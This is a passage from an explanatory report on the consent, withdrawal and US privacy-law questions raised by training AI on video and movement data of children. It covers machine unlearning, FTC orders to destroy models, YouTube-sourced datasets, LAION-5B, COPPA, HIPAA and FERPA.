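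Parental consent is hard to justify by the child's best interests, because filming for a dataset seldom benefits the child who is filmed. Parents are instead accepting a small burden on her behalf for the sake of other children. That can be a decent thing to do, but it is justified only if the burden stays small.

The opposing view is that the record outlasts the parent's authority, which ends when the child becomes an adult. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should preserve certain choices until the child can make them. Whether to let strangers study one's face, body and early developmental scores is plausibly such a choice. *Children and the Cars that Watch Them* (Bala, 2025) argues that relying on parental notice and choice neglects children's own privacy interests. It concerns self-driving cars, where parents who want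 monitoring for safety often authorise mass data collection without knowing it. *Your Child Is Not a Dataset* (Lyu, 2026), published by a youth-rights group, objects to parents using their children's private moments as data for AI.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests a primary consideration (Article 3) and recognises parents' responsibility to guide the child. It also gives children a right to have their views taken seriously (Article 12), to privacy (Article 16) and to protection from exploitation (Article 36). The UN committee that monitors the treaty applied it to digital technology in its General Comment No. 25 of 2021. The committee says that the child or, depending on age and capacity, a parent must consent before anyone processes the child's data. It also wants children to be able to withdraw consent, and to have data deleted that others hold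 unlawfully or unnecessarily, though it allows exceptions. It warned that intrusions on privacy can still affect children later in life. The comment is not binding, and the United States has never ratified the Convention.

On this reading, a parent may decide for a young child if the child can later undo the decision. Most of the dispute is then about whether the decision can be reversed. Parents have a good claim to let a laboratory keep film that it can delete on request, but a much weaker claim to allow a public release that nobody can reverse. A project planning such a release should consider waiting until the participants are old enough to decide for themselves.

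A dispute over children's voices raises the same issue. In June 2026 the Agents of Young Performers Association, a UK group, accused an unnamed major studio in its *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026) of offering child voice actors take-it-or-leave-it contracts that allow AI use of their voices in all commercial assets of a franchise. TheWrap's *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* reports that Hasbro, which produces *Peppa Pig*, said it knew of the letter but could not comment on specific negotiations. By 2 December the letter had 2,042 signatures, 1,779 of them verified, including some from outside the UK.

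The signatories say that a parent's approval should never be a blanket licence to clone a child's voice or train on it. They ask for an exemption from all AI use, but their closing sentence rejects only contracts that surrender voice rights indefinitely and without limits. The narrower demand would let a parent agree to one defined use. The parallel with film is also incomplete, because a studio can use a cloned voice instead of hiring the actor, whereas a program that detects delayed walking takes no work from the children who helped train it. The objection to a permanent asset that the child was too young to refuse still applies to training datasets.

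### What happens when the child turns 18?

HHS tells researchers to obtain consent from participants who come of age during a study, because parental permission and childhood assent are not equivalent to an adult's consent. Unless the review board waives this requirement, it still applies after the last visit if researchers are analysing data from which they can readily identify the person. NIH applies the same rule when participants turn 18.

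Waivers can make the rule much weaker. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Obtaining Informed Consent from Adults Who Were Children When Enrolled* (2025) says that its boards will generally treat fresh consent as impracticable if no visits or procedures remain, even when a database still holds the person's identifiable information. An archive of children's videos fits that description. Boards should be slower to grant the waiver for film than for a table of measurements. A team that needs only joint positions would also find a waiver hard to justify, because it could work without the faces.

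When Johns Hopkins requires fresh consent, researchers who use its short form must show participants the full consent form their parents signed. This is good practice because a person filmed at three is unlikely to remember the project and may never have heard of it.

Finding that person is a separate problem, because families move and a child filmed at two will not be an adult for another sixteen years. Some of the children in Kim and colleagues' dataset will not come of age until the late 2030s, and the data are already in open repositories. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia advises researchers who have no continuing contact with participants to delete every link between the data and the master list of names. This protects people who gave blood samples, but a laboratory that did it with video would still have recordings of a person's face and no way to contact them.

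Withdrawal deadlines can also pass before the child grows up. Under the University of Auckland form, the right to withdraw a six-year-old's data lapses when the child is about seven. The form gives the participant no right to withdraw the data as an adult, even though the university keeps the data for the first eight years of adulthood.

### Following a withdrawal request

If a mother withdraws her daughter from a study two years after a laboratory filmed the girl, US rules do not automatically require the laboratory to delete her data. HHS guidance from 2010 lets researchers keep and analyse data they collected before a withdrawal, as long as the analysis stays within the approved study. They may also agree to destroy the data, so much depends on what the permission form promised.

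The original video is the easiest part to remove, provided that the laboratory still knows which code belongs to the girl. In Kim and colleagues' arrangement, three cameras film each child doing four tasks at least five times each, which produces 60 clips or more per child. The laboratory also has to delete backups and any stills in slides or training materials. If other children appear in a clip, deleting it destroys their data too, so staff may have to edit her out instead.

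Deleting the video does not delete the skeleton files or the experts' scores. The skeleton files may include the raw output of the pose-estimation software, a cleaned copy and a copy with positions relative to the neck. A careful laboratory labels all of a child's data with the same code. If it has destroyed the list that matches codes to names, it may have no practical way to tell which skeleton is the child's and therefore be unable to carry out the request. A permission form should warn parents about this, because they might otherwise assume that destroying the list has only benefits for privacy.

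Copies held by others are even harder to delete. Removing her files from a public repository doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. If the laboratory gave the data only to approved users, it knows whom to contact and can require them to delete her files if the agreement included that term, though it still has to take their word that they have done so.

### Why is a model harder to change than a file?

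One child's data is easy to remove from some calculations. If 100 children have an average height of 105 cm and one who is 115 cm tall withdraws, the new average is (100 × 105 − 115) / 99, or about 104.9 cm. This calculation doesn't require the other children's individual heights.

A neural network does not allow such a subtraction. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them many thousands of times:

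new weights = old weights − η × g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the error on the current clips would change if each weight changed slightly, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on every clip the network has already processed. If the girl's clips had been missing from an early step, every later step would have been slightly different. No separate part of the finished file contains her contribution, and deleting her video changes none of the weights.

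A trained model can sometimes reveal that a child was in its training data, even though her influence on it may be tiny and a program that classifies movements does not usually output pictures of anyone. Someone who has both the model and a recording of the child can test for this, because models tend to make more confident predictions about examples they were trained on. If the model was trained only on infants at high risk of a neurological disorder, a positive result would reveal something about that infant's health.

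The cleanest remedy is for the laboratory to discard the model and train a new one from scratch without the child's data. This is usually affordable for a small network that learns from skeletons, and a laboratory that calls it impossible should have to explain why. For a very large model, it can be prohibitively expensive. Retraining also requires the other children's data, so a laboratory that has deleted its training files on schedule can no longer do it. A short storage period therefore conflicts with a lasting right to withdraw from the model. Retraining also does not remove copies of the old model that the laboratory has already sold or published.

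Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the influence of particular data with less work than full retraining. In one approach, which must be planned before training, the developer divides the children into groups, trains a separate small model on each group and combines the models' answers. With 399 children in ten groups, a withdrawal means retraining one model on about 40 children instead of all ten models. The removal is exact if all of the child's clips were in that group. But each model learns from far fewer children, which can reduce accuracy, and datasets of children are already small.

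Other methods adjust the weights of a finished model, for example by training it to do worse on the withdrawn clips while keeping its performance on the rest. These methods are approximate, and in 2025 and 2026 practical versions for deep networks generally did not guarantee that the result matched a model that had never used the data. Checking is also difficult, because the natural comparison is with a retrained model, and retraining is what these methods are meant to avoid. In work on language models, researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material by compressing the model or training it a little more. A laboratory that relies on approximate unlearning should therefore claim only to have reduced the child's influence on the model, not to have removed it.

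### Orders to destroy models

Regulators have used a blunter remedy. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app that recorded the food intake, activity and weight of children as young as eight. According to the complaint, the sign-up process encouraged children under 13 to say they were older, and hundreds later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13.

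The companies had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had collected illegally from children under 13 and destroy any algorithms derived from it. They could keep personal information if they obtained the parents' consent afterwards. The order covered models "developed in whole or in part" with the children's data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), so the companies could not save a model by showing that most of its training data came from adults. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies the case as the first to use this remedy under COPPA, the US children's online privacy law.

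Two cases followed in May 2023. Edmodo, an online classroom platform, had to destroy models and algorithms it had developed with children's information collected without authorisation from a parent or school. Amazon paid $25 million over children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant. The government alleged that Amazon had kept written transcripts of what children said even after parents asked it to delete their information. Keeping a skeleton file after deleting the video it came from is a close equivalent. The Amazon order required the company to delete certain recordings and barred it from using them to train algorithms, which is narrower than an order to destroy finished models.

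All three cases concerned online services that the government accused of breaking children's privacy law, and none involved film of children's movements. If a mother gave valid permission for a university study and later changes her mind, the FTC orders give her no right to have the model destroyed. She has to rely on the permission form and on any data-protection law that applies to the laboratory.

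## Can videos of children that are already online be used?

Researchers have repeatedly built datasets from videos of children that other people had posted online. *ChildPlay* (Tafasca, Gupta and Odobez, 2023) presents one such dataset and lists two others. One has 1,176 images of 104 people, partly from YouTube, and the other has 700 pictures of more than 140 infants from YouTube and Google Images.

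US research rules often allow researchers to use these videos without parental permission. Whether that is also fair to the families depends on who posted the video, who it was meant for, and what the researchers share.

### Babies on YouTube as a healthy comparison group

In 2019 Chambers and colleagues published raw keypoints for healthy babies in YouTube videos and for at-risk infants filmed in a laboratory. They also published the search terms they had used to find the YouTube videos, along with the videos' addresses. The list of published files includes no YouTube footage, and the release's description does not mention any contact with the families. As far as the release shows, the uploaders had agreed only to YouTube's terms.

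Segado, Chambers and colleagues (2024) later used a more recent program to extract a new set of keypoints from the same collection, which they published as *coco formatted infant pose estimates*. The release lists 94 infants from YouTube and 19 exclusions, eight of them because twins overlapped in the picture.

Some of the same researchers were more cautious with hospital videos. In *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*, Segado, Prosser and colleagues (2026) used videos of 1,053 infants from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, whose parents had agreed to recording for clinical care. According to the paper, privacy and ethical constraints make it prohibitive to share videos "and even keypoint time series" between clinical sites. The team instead released 38 summary measures of each infant's posture and movement.

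The 2024 release also included keypoints from 19 infants in the clinical group, so the difference in treatment is not simply between hospital and YouTube videos. Still, if a skeleton sequence is too sensitive for one hospital to send to another, it is hard to see why anyone should be able to download one made from a YouTube video of a baby. One possible answer is that the keypoints reveal nothing new because the video is already public, but that is true only while the video stays online.

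### ChildPlay Gaze

ChildPlay Gaze is a dataset for training software to work out where a person in a video is looking. Unusual gaze patterns can be a sign of autism, but Tafasca and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland note that earlier studies of children's gaze relied on private datasets because the film was so sensitive. They used YouTube videos so that others could use the film too.

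The dataset has 401 clips, averaging ten seconds each and totalling 120,549 frames, from 95 videos on 44 channels. The videos were found by searching for phrases such as "childcare center" and "kids observation", and were downloaded with their sound. The children range from toddlers to pre-teenagers, and the settings include homes, schools, childcare facilities and therapy centres. Seven people marked the heads of up to three people in each clip and the point each person was looking at.

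Training on the ChildPlay videos made Tafasca and colleagues' model more accurate, especially for children. In the preprint, they tested how often the model was right when it predicted that someone was looking at another person's head. Before the training, it was right 51% of the time for children and 68% for adults. Afterwards, the figures were 60% and 70%. Without film of children, the gap in accuracy between children and adults would probably have stayed larger in such software.

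An ethics committee approved the collection and annotation of the videos, and Tafasca and colleagues state that national law allows researchers to download YouTube videos for training and annotation. About a tenth of the material carried a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse it with credit, and the rest was under YouTube's default licence. None of this amounts to parental permission. A Creative Commons licence comes from the copyright holder, which could be a nursery, and it covers copying the film, not the privacy of the children in it. In describing how they collected the videos, Tafasca and colleagues do not mention asking uploaders or parents for permission.

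Idiap shares the annotations, scripts for extracting the frames and links to the videos. Idiap (2022) took a similar approach with an earlier dataset meant to help software detect people under 18, releasing 4,260 YouTube video identifiers with age labels.

Other projects have since reused the ChildPlay clips. *ChildPlay-Hand* (Farkhondeh, Tafasca and Odobez, 2024) labelled what each hand was doing, such as grasping, holding or throwing an object. Idiap's *VSGaze* (2025) combined the gaze labels with those from other datasets. Both projects received funding from a Swiss grant for the "digital phenotyping" of autism in children (using computers to measure signs of the condition). A parent who posted a video of a child playing with toys might welcome that research, but is unlikely to have expected it.

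### Sports videos from a coaching app

The third dataset came from Coach's Eye, an app in which people filmed athletes to analyse their technique. Researchers at Michigan State University built the dataset with TechSmith, the company behind the app, from videos that users had made public. The abstract of *Sports Videos in the Wild (SVW)* gives its size as 4,100 videos. Jordan's *The Wild World of Computer Vision Datasets*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, gives 85,000, which is probably the number the researchers chose from.

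The account holder had agreed to the app's terms, which gave TechSmith an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use public videos and to pass that right to others. According to Jordan, the terms did not mention research. They also gave no assurance that the people in the videos had agreed to anything. The arrangement depended on coaches having asked their athletes for permission.

Some of those athletes were children, and other children appeared as spectators. Jordan found visible faces, school uniforms, team numbers, bedrooms and garages. Swimming and gymnastics clothes show the outline of the body, and some clips show failed attempts that could embarrass the person. Unlike Idiap, the researchers released the videos themselves, to anyone who answered three questions on an online form.

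### What happens when an uploader deletes the video?

Sharing links gives the uploader some control. If a family deletes a ChildPlay video from YouTube, new users can no longer download it, but earlier users keep any copies they have downloaded. The head positions and gaze labels remain in the annotation files, though they reveal little without the video.

A parent who deletes a video from YouTube may not have withdrawn it from the research. *ChildPlay Dataset*, a copy of the project's instructions that a third party posted, invites users to write to Tafasca or Odobez if some videos are no longer on YouTube. This suggests, but does not prove, that the researchers keep copies and would supply them.

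Deleting a video has less effect on the infant dataset, because the keypoints are separate and remain available. The parent may never learn that they exist. The videos also remained in use. The 2024 release contains new keypoints, which software can extract only from images, so the team must have kept the videos or downloaded them again.

Deleting a video from the app would not remove the researchers' copy in the sports dataset or any copy that someone had downloaded from them. The family could ask the university to remove the video, but the app's licence was irrevocable, and a child filmed by a coach may not know which dataset to ask about.

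Researchers could do better with little effort by checking the links every few months and, when a video disappears, deleting their own copy and the keypoints made from it. They would need to record which address each set of keypoints came from. A video can also disappear because YouTube removed it or closed the account, but researchers who cannot tell the reason should assume that the family wanted it gone.

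### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

The best-known investigation of children's images in training data concerns photographs, not videos. It examined LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to captioned online images. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled the dataset from public web pages, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch examined images in the dataset, with their captions and web addresses, for children a stranger could identify. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states. Its later report *Australia* described 190 photographs of children, who came from every Australian state and territory. One photograph showed two boys, aged 3 and 4, in front of a mural, and its caption gave their full names, ages and preschool in Perth.

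By September the totals had risen to 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The organisation had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset's 5.85 billion images, or fewer than about 5,850. Finding 720 children in so few images suggests that Han searched where such photographs were likely to be, not at random, so the result cannot be scaled up to the whole dataset. The investigation establishes that identifiable children were in the dataset, and the true number is almost certainly higher than 720.

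LAION had already withdrawn the dataset in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links. LAION (2024) says that Human Rights Watch had reported 399 links, that only some of them led to private information about children, and that it removed every match anyway. The two organisations' counts differ, and this may not be only because one counts links and the other counts children. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photographs it had identified to LAION were gone from the new version.

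The removal did not change models that developers had already trained. The photographs may still be on the websites where LAION found them, and people who downloaded the old dataset may still have it, although LAION urged them to switch to the new version. Human Rights Watch points out that it could inspect LAION-5B only because the dataset was open, whereas companies' private datasets go unexamined.

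LAION-5B carries different risks from a movement dataset. People have used image generators trained on it to make sexually explicit pictures of real children, which a program that classifies how a baby kicks cannot do. But many of the photographs had been seen by few people, and Han could not find them through an ordinary search. The same can be true of videos. One of the photographs was a still from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which kept it out of YouTube's search results.

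### Does posting a video make it fair to use?

One argument for reuse is that researchers see only what the uploader has already made public. The child also does not have to travel or perform a task, and the research may help other children, as ChildPlay's results suggest.

US research rules give this argument considerable support. When researchers have no contact with a person, the federal rules apply only if the information they obtain is both identifiable and private. Behaviour counts as private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording it in that setting. Information also counts as private if someone provided it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. Even if a video is both identifiable and private, the rules exempt its reuse if it is publicly available, including in research on children.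 A project that only downloads public videos may therefore need no parental permission under these rules.

However, the rules do not define "publicly available", so it is unclear whether the unlisted YouTube video qualifies. Anyone with the link could watch it, but its creator had tried to limit who would find it. An exemption also applies only to the federal requirements. It does not mean that the family agreed, and it does not override other laws, including European data-protection law, which has its own grounds for using data without consent.

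The main objection is that people post videos with an audience in mind. A mother who posts a video of her baby kicking so that his grandparents can see it has accepted that a stranger might watch it too. She has not agreed that a laboratory may copy the video, convert her son's movements into keypoints, publish them as a standard of healthy development and keep them after she deletes the original. In response to Human Rights Watch, LAION said that children and their guardians were responsible for removing personal photographs from the internet, but parents have little reason to remove a picture if they do not know that anyone is collecting it.

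This objection is persuasive for small family accounts. It is weaker for a channel that films its children for a large audience of strangers and earns money from it. Even then, the parents chose to have people watch the videos, not to have models trained on them, and the child may not have agreed to either.

Researchers can often avoid the dispute by asking uploaders for permission. The 95 videos in ChildPlay came from 44 channels, so 44 messages would have reached every uploader. Some would have refused or never replied, which would have made the dataset smaller. It would be impossible to write to the owners of 5.85 billion images, which is a better reason to try to filter out identifiable children than to assume that their parents would agree.

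### When the uploader is not the child's parent

The argument from public posting relies on the family having chosen to post, but often somebody else did. Human Rights Watch found photographs that schools had uploaded and others from photographers whom families had hired for portraits. In the sports dataset, the account holder could be a coach. A search for "childcare center" is also likely to return videos that nurseries made to advertise themselves.

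In these cases the parent may never have decided whether the video should go online. A nursery may hold signed photo-release forms, but a parent who allows a picture on its website has not agreed to research on the child's gaze. The setting can also reveal something the parent would have kept private. A clip from a therapy centre suggests that the child has a condition needing treatment, even if nobody in it mentions one.

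A parent also cannot delete a video that someone else, such as a coach, has posted, and she may not know that it exists. Even a parent who posted a video herself can consent only for her own child, not for the classmates filmed at the same birthday party.

If someone other than a parent uploaded a video, researchers should ask that person what the families of the children in it agreed to. If the uploader cannot answer, the researchers should leave the video out or find the parents. When the uploader is a nursery, reaching the parents need not be difficult, because staff usually know every child in the clip and can pass on a letter.

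## When does US privacy law protect a child's video or movement data?

No single US privacy law covers every recording of a child. The rules depend mostly on who holds the recording and how they got it, so the same clip can be subject to strict limits on a hospital's server and very few on a data contractor's. The most important laws are the children's online privacy rule, health-privacy law, education-records law and state biometric laws. They apply in addition to any research permission rules.

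### Whom does the children's online privacy rule bind?

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a regulation called the COPPA Rule. The Federal Trade Commission (2025) published the current version and explained its amendments, which took effect on 23 June 2025. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

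The rule applies to operators of commercial websites and online services, including apps and connected toys, that are directed to children under 13. It also applies to operators of general-audience services who actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. An operator must notify parents and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before collecting, using or disclosing the information. The rule does not cover children aged 13 or older, so it would not have helped the 13-to-17-year-olds whose parents filmed them for Google's age-estimation project.

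Any video containing a child's image counts as personal information. An app for young children that uploads video of its users therefore needs consent even if it does not collect their names.

The COPPA rule usually does not cover filming by a university. It applies only to information that an operator collects online from a child, and a laboratory camera that records to the university's own disks collects nothing online. The rule also excludes non-profit organisations that are exempt from the FTC's general consumer-protection powers, as many universities are. A company that supplies the laboratory with a commercial app for children can still be an operator itself.

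COPPA usually does not cover film from parents either. FTC staff explain in their guidance that the law does not apply to information about children that comes from adults. If a father films his five-year-old and sends the clip to a data contractor, COPPA does not cover it, even though the child is the only person in it. Services aimed primarily at children are an exception, because they must assume that whoever uploads a picture is a child. COPPA could also apply to a contractor that asked children to record themselves on its website.

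Under the same guidance, an app does not "collect" a photograph if it only processes the picture on the child's device and never transmits it. By that logic, a pose-estimation app could find a child's joints on the phone, delete the video and send only the joint positions to the company. The company would never have collected a video, and its duties would depend on whether the joint positions are themselves personal information.

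### Is a skeleton sequence a "gait pattern"?

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission proposed adding biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information. The proposal's list of examples ended with "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". Many companies and trade groups called this phrase vague or too broad. kidSAFE, which runs a compliance programme for children's services, asked whether it would cover tracking a child's motion in a virtual-reality game.

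The Commission removed the phrase. The final definition covers biometric identifiers that "can be used" to recognise a person automatically or semi-automatically, and its examples include fingerprints, voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns. The definition does not mention skeletons or keypoints, so it can be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, a skeleton sequence is the kind of derived data that the Commission decided to leave out. The Commission explained that the deleted phrase might cover data that cannot yet be used to identify and contact a particular person. On this view, a gait pattern is a template built to recognise people, like a facial template built from a photograph, and a list of joint coordinates is only raw material for such a template. COPPA also limits the Commission to adding identifiers that permit someone to contact a specific individual, which, on this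 reading, a skeleton sequence does not do.

The broad reading rests on the words "can be used" in the definition. Several industry groups asked the Commission to write "is used" instead, so that the definition would apply only to companies that actually recognise people. The Commission refused, partly because companies might otherwise collect sensitive data and keep it to use later. It also said the definition was still meant to cover images converted into numerical templates that can identify a person. As evidence that movement can identify people, it cited a study of gait identification from limb-joint movement and another that identified individual virtual-reality users among more than 50,000 by their head and hand movements. Neither study was specifically about children.

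The broad reading fits the final text better, at least for walking. The Commission deleted the phrase on derived data, so data calculated from a child's gait is not automatically covered. The remaining test is whether software can recognise the child from the file, regardless of the company's purpose. A skeleton of a child walking for a minute is much more likely to meet that test than one of a child balancing on one foot for a second, and a single developmental score is very unlikely to meet it. Even a baby's kicking could qualify if software could recognise the baby from it, because the examples are not a complete list and the Commission also mentioned "other movement patterns".

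The result of this test depends on what recognition software can do, so a file that doesn't meet the definition when a company collects it could meet it a few years later.

Many companies will not need to answer the question. The definition also includes any information about a child that an operator collects online from the child and combines with another listed identifier, such as a name, a telephone number or a device number that can be used to follow a user across different services. If an app stores a skeleton under the child's account with such a device number attached, the skeleton is personal information on either reading. The dispute matters mainly for skeletons that a company receives or keeps with nothing else attached.

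The Commission declined to treat every avatar made from a child's picture as personal information, because it lacked evidence that avatars identify anyone. It also declined to exempt biometric identifiers that a company deletes promptly. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had asked the Commission to allow motion capture that turns a player's movements into those of an unrealistic character. Under the final rule, such a feature needs parental consent if the operator collects a recognisable gait pattern from a child, however briefly it keeps the data.

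Companies should also be careful about relying on older FTC staff advice, which says that an operator can post children's photos without consent after blurring their facial features and removing other personal information, such as location data. That advice is about photographs, which don't record a child's gait. The guidance still lists the old categories of personal information, which don't include biometric identifiers, and the FTC directs readers to the amended rule for current requirements.

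### Giving the data to others, and training one's own model

The rule has long required operators to let parents agree to the collection and use of their child's information without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A disclosure is integral if the service needs it to provide what the customer asked for. For example, a games console may have to pass some information to a game's publisher before the game will run. The amendments require operators to get parents' separate verifiable consent for any other disclosure to third parties.

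The Federal Trade Commission states that disclosing a child's information to third parties is not "integral" when it is done for money, for advertising, or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies". These statements appear in the commentary, not in the text of the rule, which does not mention AI. They are the agency's interpretation of "integral", and a company that ignored them would be taking an obvious risk.

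Suppose an app coaches eight-year-olds in running, and its maker wants to sell their clips to an AI developer. The notice to parents must identify the developer, or at least its type of company, and say why the clips would be disclosed. The parent must agree to the sale through a separate action, either during sign-up or later. If the parent accepts the coaching but refuses the sale, the maker may not deny the child access for that reason.

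An operator that keeps children's information to itself can obtain a parent's consent by email or text message with a follow-up step. An operator that discloses the information, for example by selling the clips, must use a stricter method to verify the parent's identity, such as a signed form, a card transaction or a check of the parent's identity document.

If the maker trains its own running-analysis model on the same clips, nothing goes to a third party, so the separate-consent requirement does not apply. The maker must still tell parents how it intends to use the information and keep to the uses they agreed to. Any material change requires fresh consent, and training a commercial model on film of children would very likely count as one if the maker had not told parents about it.

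A parent's choice is weaker in this second case. She can tell the maker to stop using her daughter's clips and delete them, but the maker may then end the service, provided it is not demanding more information than the activity reasonably requires. A company with its own AI laboratory needs one fewer consent than a rival that sends clips to an outside developer, although the two may build much the same model. A cloud provider that only supports the app's operations is not a third party, but it becomes one if it uses the clips for its own models.

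### How long can a company keep the clips?

An operator may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it was collected, and never indefinitely. The operator must also publish a written policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a time limit for deleting it.

The Federal Trade Commission originally proposed to ban retention for any "secondary purpose", and an advertising trade group asked whether improving a product would count as one. The Commission dropped the words as unnecessary and confusing, and explained that an operator can have several purposes, including improving its service, if it discloses each one. A company can therefore name model training in its policy and keep clips for that purpose until the date it has set, as long as the period is reasonable.

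The Commission refused to allow indefinite storage even for fraud prevention or for products with lifetime subscriptions. But the retention requirement covers the child's information and does not mention models trained on it. So a company that obtained proper consent and deletes its clips on time has no express duty under this part of the rule to delete the model. In the cases described earlier, the orders to destroy models followed alleged violations of the law.

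### Enforcement and proposed changes in 2026

The FTC began enforcing the updated requirements on biometric identifiers and retention policies on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids’ Privacy Update* (2026). In January 2025, FTC staff put the maximum civil penalty a court can impose at $53,088 per violation.

In the largest case of the year, the Justice Department (2026) announced on 21 August a $400 million settlement of litigation over TikTok's compliance with COPPA. TikTok was to pay $300 million immediately and the other $100 million once a court entered an order. A month later, a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree between the FTC and TikTok (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy*, 2026), which may have put the second payment in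 doubt. The case concerned a social-media service, so it does not establish how the amended definition applies to skeleton data.

The FTC has relaxed its approach to age checks. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a policy statement of 25 February 2026 says the agency will not enforce the parental-consent requirement against companies that collect children's data to verify age, if they otherwise comply with the rule. Mondaq adds that several detailed conditions apply and that the FTC intends to review the rule again to address age verification. Because the statement concerns working out a user's age, a company that saved selfies from age checks to train a better age-estimation model should not expect the same leniency.

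Congress has considered going further. On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 267 to 117 to pass a package on online privacy and safety for children and teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Key senators already opposed it because they thought it did too little to hold large technology companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. A Senate committee then advanced its own bill, as Campbell (2026) reported on 5 August in *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*. Neither vote changed the law, because the two chambers still had to agree on one text.

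### Hospital film and the two routes to de-identification

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable health information held by health insurers, by most doctors and hospitals, and by companies that handle the information for them. It has no age limit, and a parent normally exercises a young child's rights. If a hospital films a baby to check for cerebral palsy, HIPAA protects the film. HIPAA does not protect the same film on the mother's phone, but if she sends it to the hospital for the baby's care, the hospital's copy is protected.

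To use identifiable film for research, a hospital generally needs a parent's written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics board or privacy board. If the authorisation lets the hospital send the film to a company that HIPAA does not cover, HIPAA does not protect the company's copy, and the form must warn the parent of this. The hospital can also de-identify the film in one of two ways, after which HIPAA no longer restricts it.

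The "safe harbor" method is a checklist. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the child and to the child's relatives, employers and household members. They include:

- names, and addresses more precise than a state, with a limited exception for the first digits of postcodes;
- all parts of dates except the year, such as the dates of birth and filming;
- medical record numbers and device numbers;
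- full-face photographs and comparable images;
- biometric identifiers, including fingerprints and voiceprints;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify the child.

This checklist is hard to apply to video. Staff have to deal with the child's face, the mother's face if she leans into the picture, her voice as she says the baby's name, the date in the file's metadata and the label on the crib. A distinctive birthmark on the baby's leg could count as a unique characteristic. The baby's age in weeks, which the general movements assessment depends on, can usually stay, but the exact filming date must be removed.

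A skeleton sequence avoids most of these problems but raises the same difficulty as under COPPA. HIPAA's list does not name gait, but it includes the open category "biometric identifiers", and its last item covers any unique identifying characteristic. A hospital could reasonably argue that five seconds of a newborn's joint positions fit neither description. That argument would be harder to make for several minutes of a ten-year-old walking, especially if the hospital's own engineers had shown they could match the child's recordings.

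The other method is "expert determination". Someone with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must conclude that there is only a very small risk that an expected recipient could identify the child from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and does not define an expert by any particular degree or licence.

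An invented example shows what the expert has to weigh. A hospital plans to release skeletons of 1,000 children. The expert estimates that a recipient has a 1% chance of holding another, named recording of any given child, and that software would then match the two correctly half the time:

risk per child = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%

expected number of children identified = 1,000 × 0.005 = 5

Half a per cent may sound very small, but it may not seem so when expressed as five identified children. The first estimate also depends on who receives the data. A university team that signs an agreement and has no other film of the children presents much less risk than release on a public website, where the recipient could be a social-media company with billions of videos. Expert determination suits movement data better than the checklist because it can take such differences into account, but its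 result is only as reliable as the expert's estimates, and there is little evidence from children to base them on.

### Classroom film

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents the right to see their children's education records and some control over who else sees them. It applies to schools and other institutions that receive money from US Department of Education programmes, which includes most state schools but excludes many private nurseries. The rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering higher education, whichever comes first.

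Under FERPA, a video is an education record if it relates directly to a student and is maintained by the school or someone acting for it. According to Department of Education guidance, whether a video relates directly to a student depends largely on its focus. If a teacher films a boy hopping to assess his coordination, the clip relates directly to him. A girl who walks past in the background is usually not a subject of the record, so FERPA may give her parents no say over the clip, even though she is plainly visible. This distinction suits machine learning poorly because pose-estimation software produces a skeleton for the girl as well as the boy.

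Protection also depends on who keeps the film. If university researchers record a class for their own study and the school never holds a copy, the film may not be an education record. The parents' main protection is then the research permission rules, where those apply.

A school normally needs a parent's signed and dated consent before it gives an identifiable record to an outsider. Consent is not needed in some cases, such as when a contractor works under the school's direct control on a service the school would otherwise perform itself, or when an organisation conducts a study for the school on how to improve teaching. The study exception requires a written agreement and the eventual destruction of identifiable information. Neither exception gives a company a general right to build products from film of pupils.

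FERPA also lets a school release records after removing everything that identifies pupils. The school must reasonably conclude that nobody could identify a pupil from what remains, taking into account other releases and other reasonably available information. Part of the test is whether a reasonable person in the school community could identify the pupil without personal knowledge of the circumstances. The regulations count biometric records as identifying information, including measurable behavioural characteristics that allow automated recognition. Their examples include handwriting but not gait, so it is as unclear for a school as for an app maker whether skeleton data counts.

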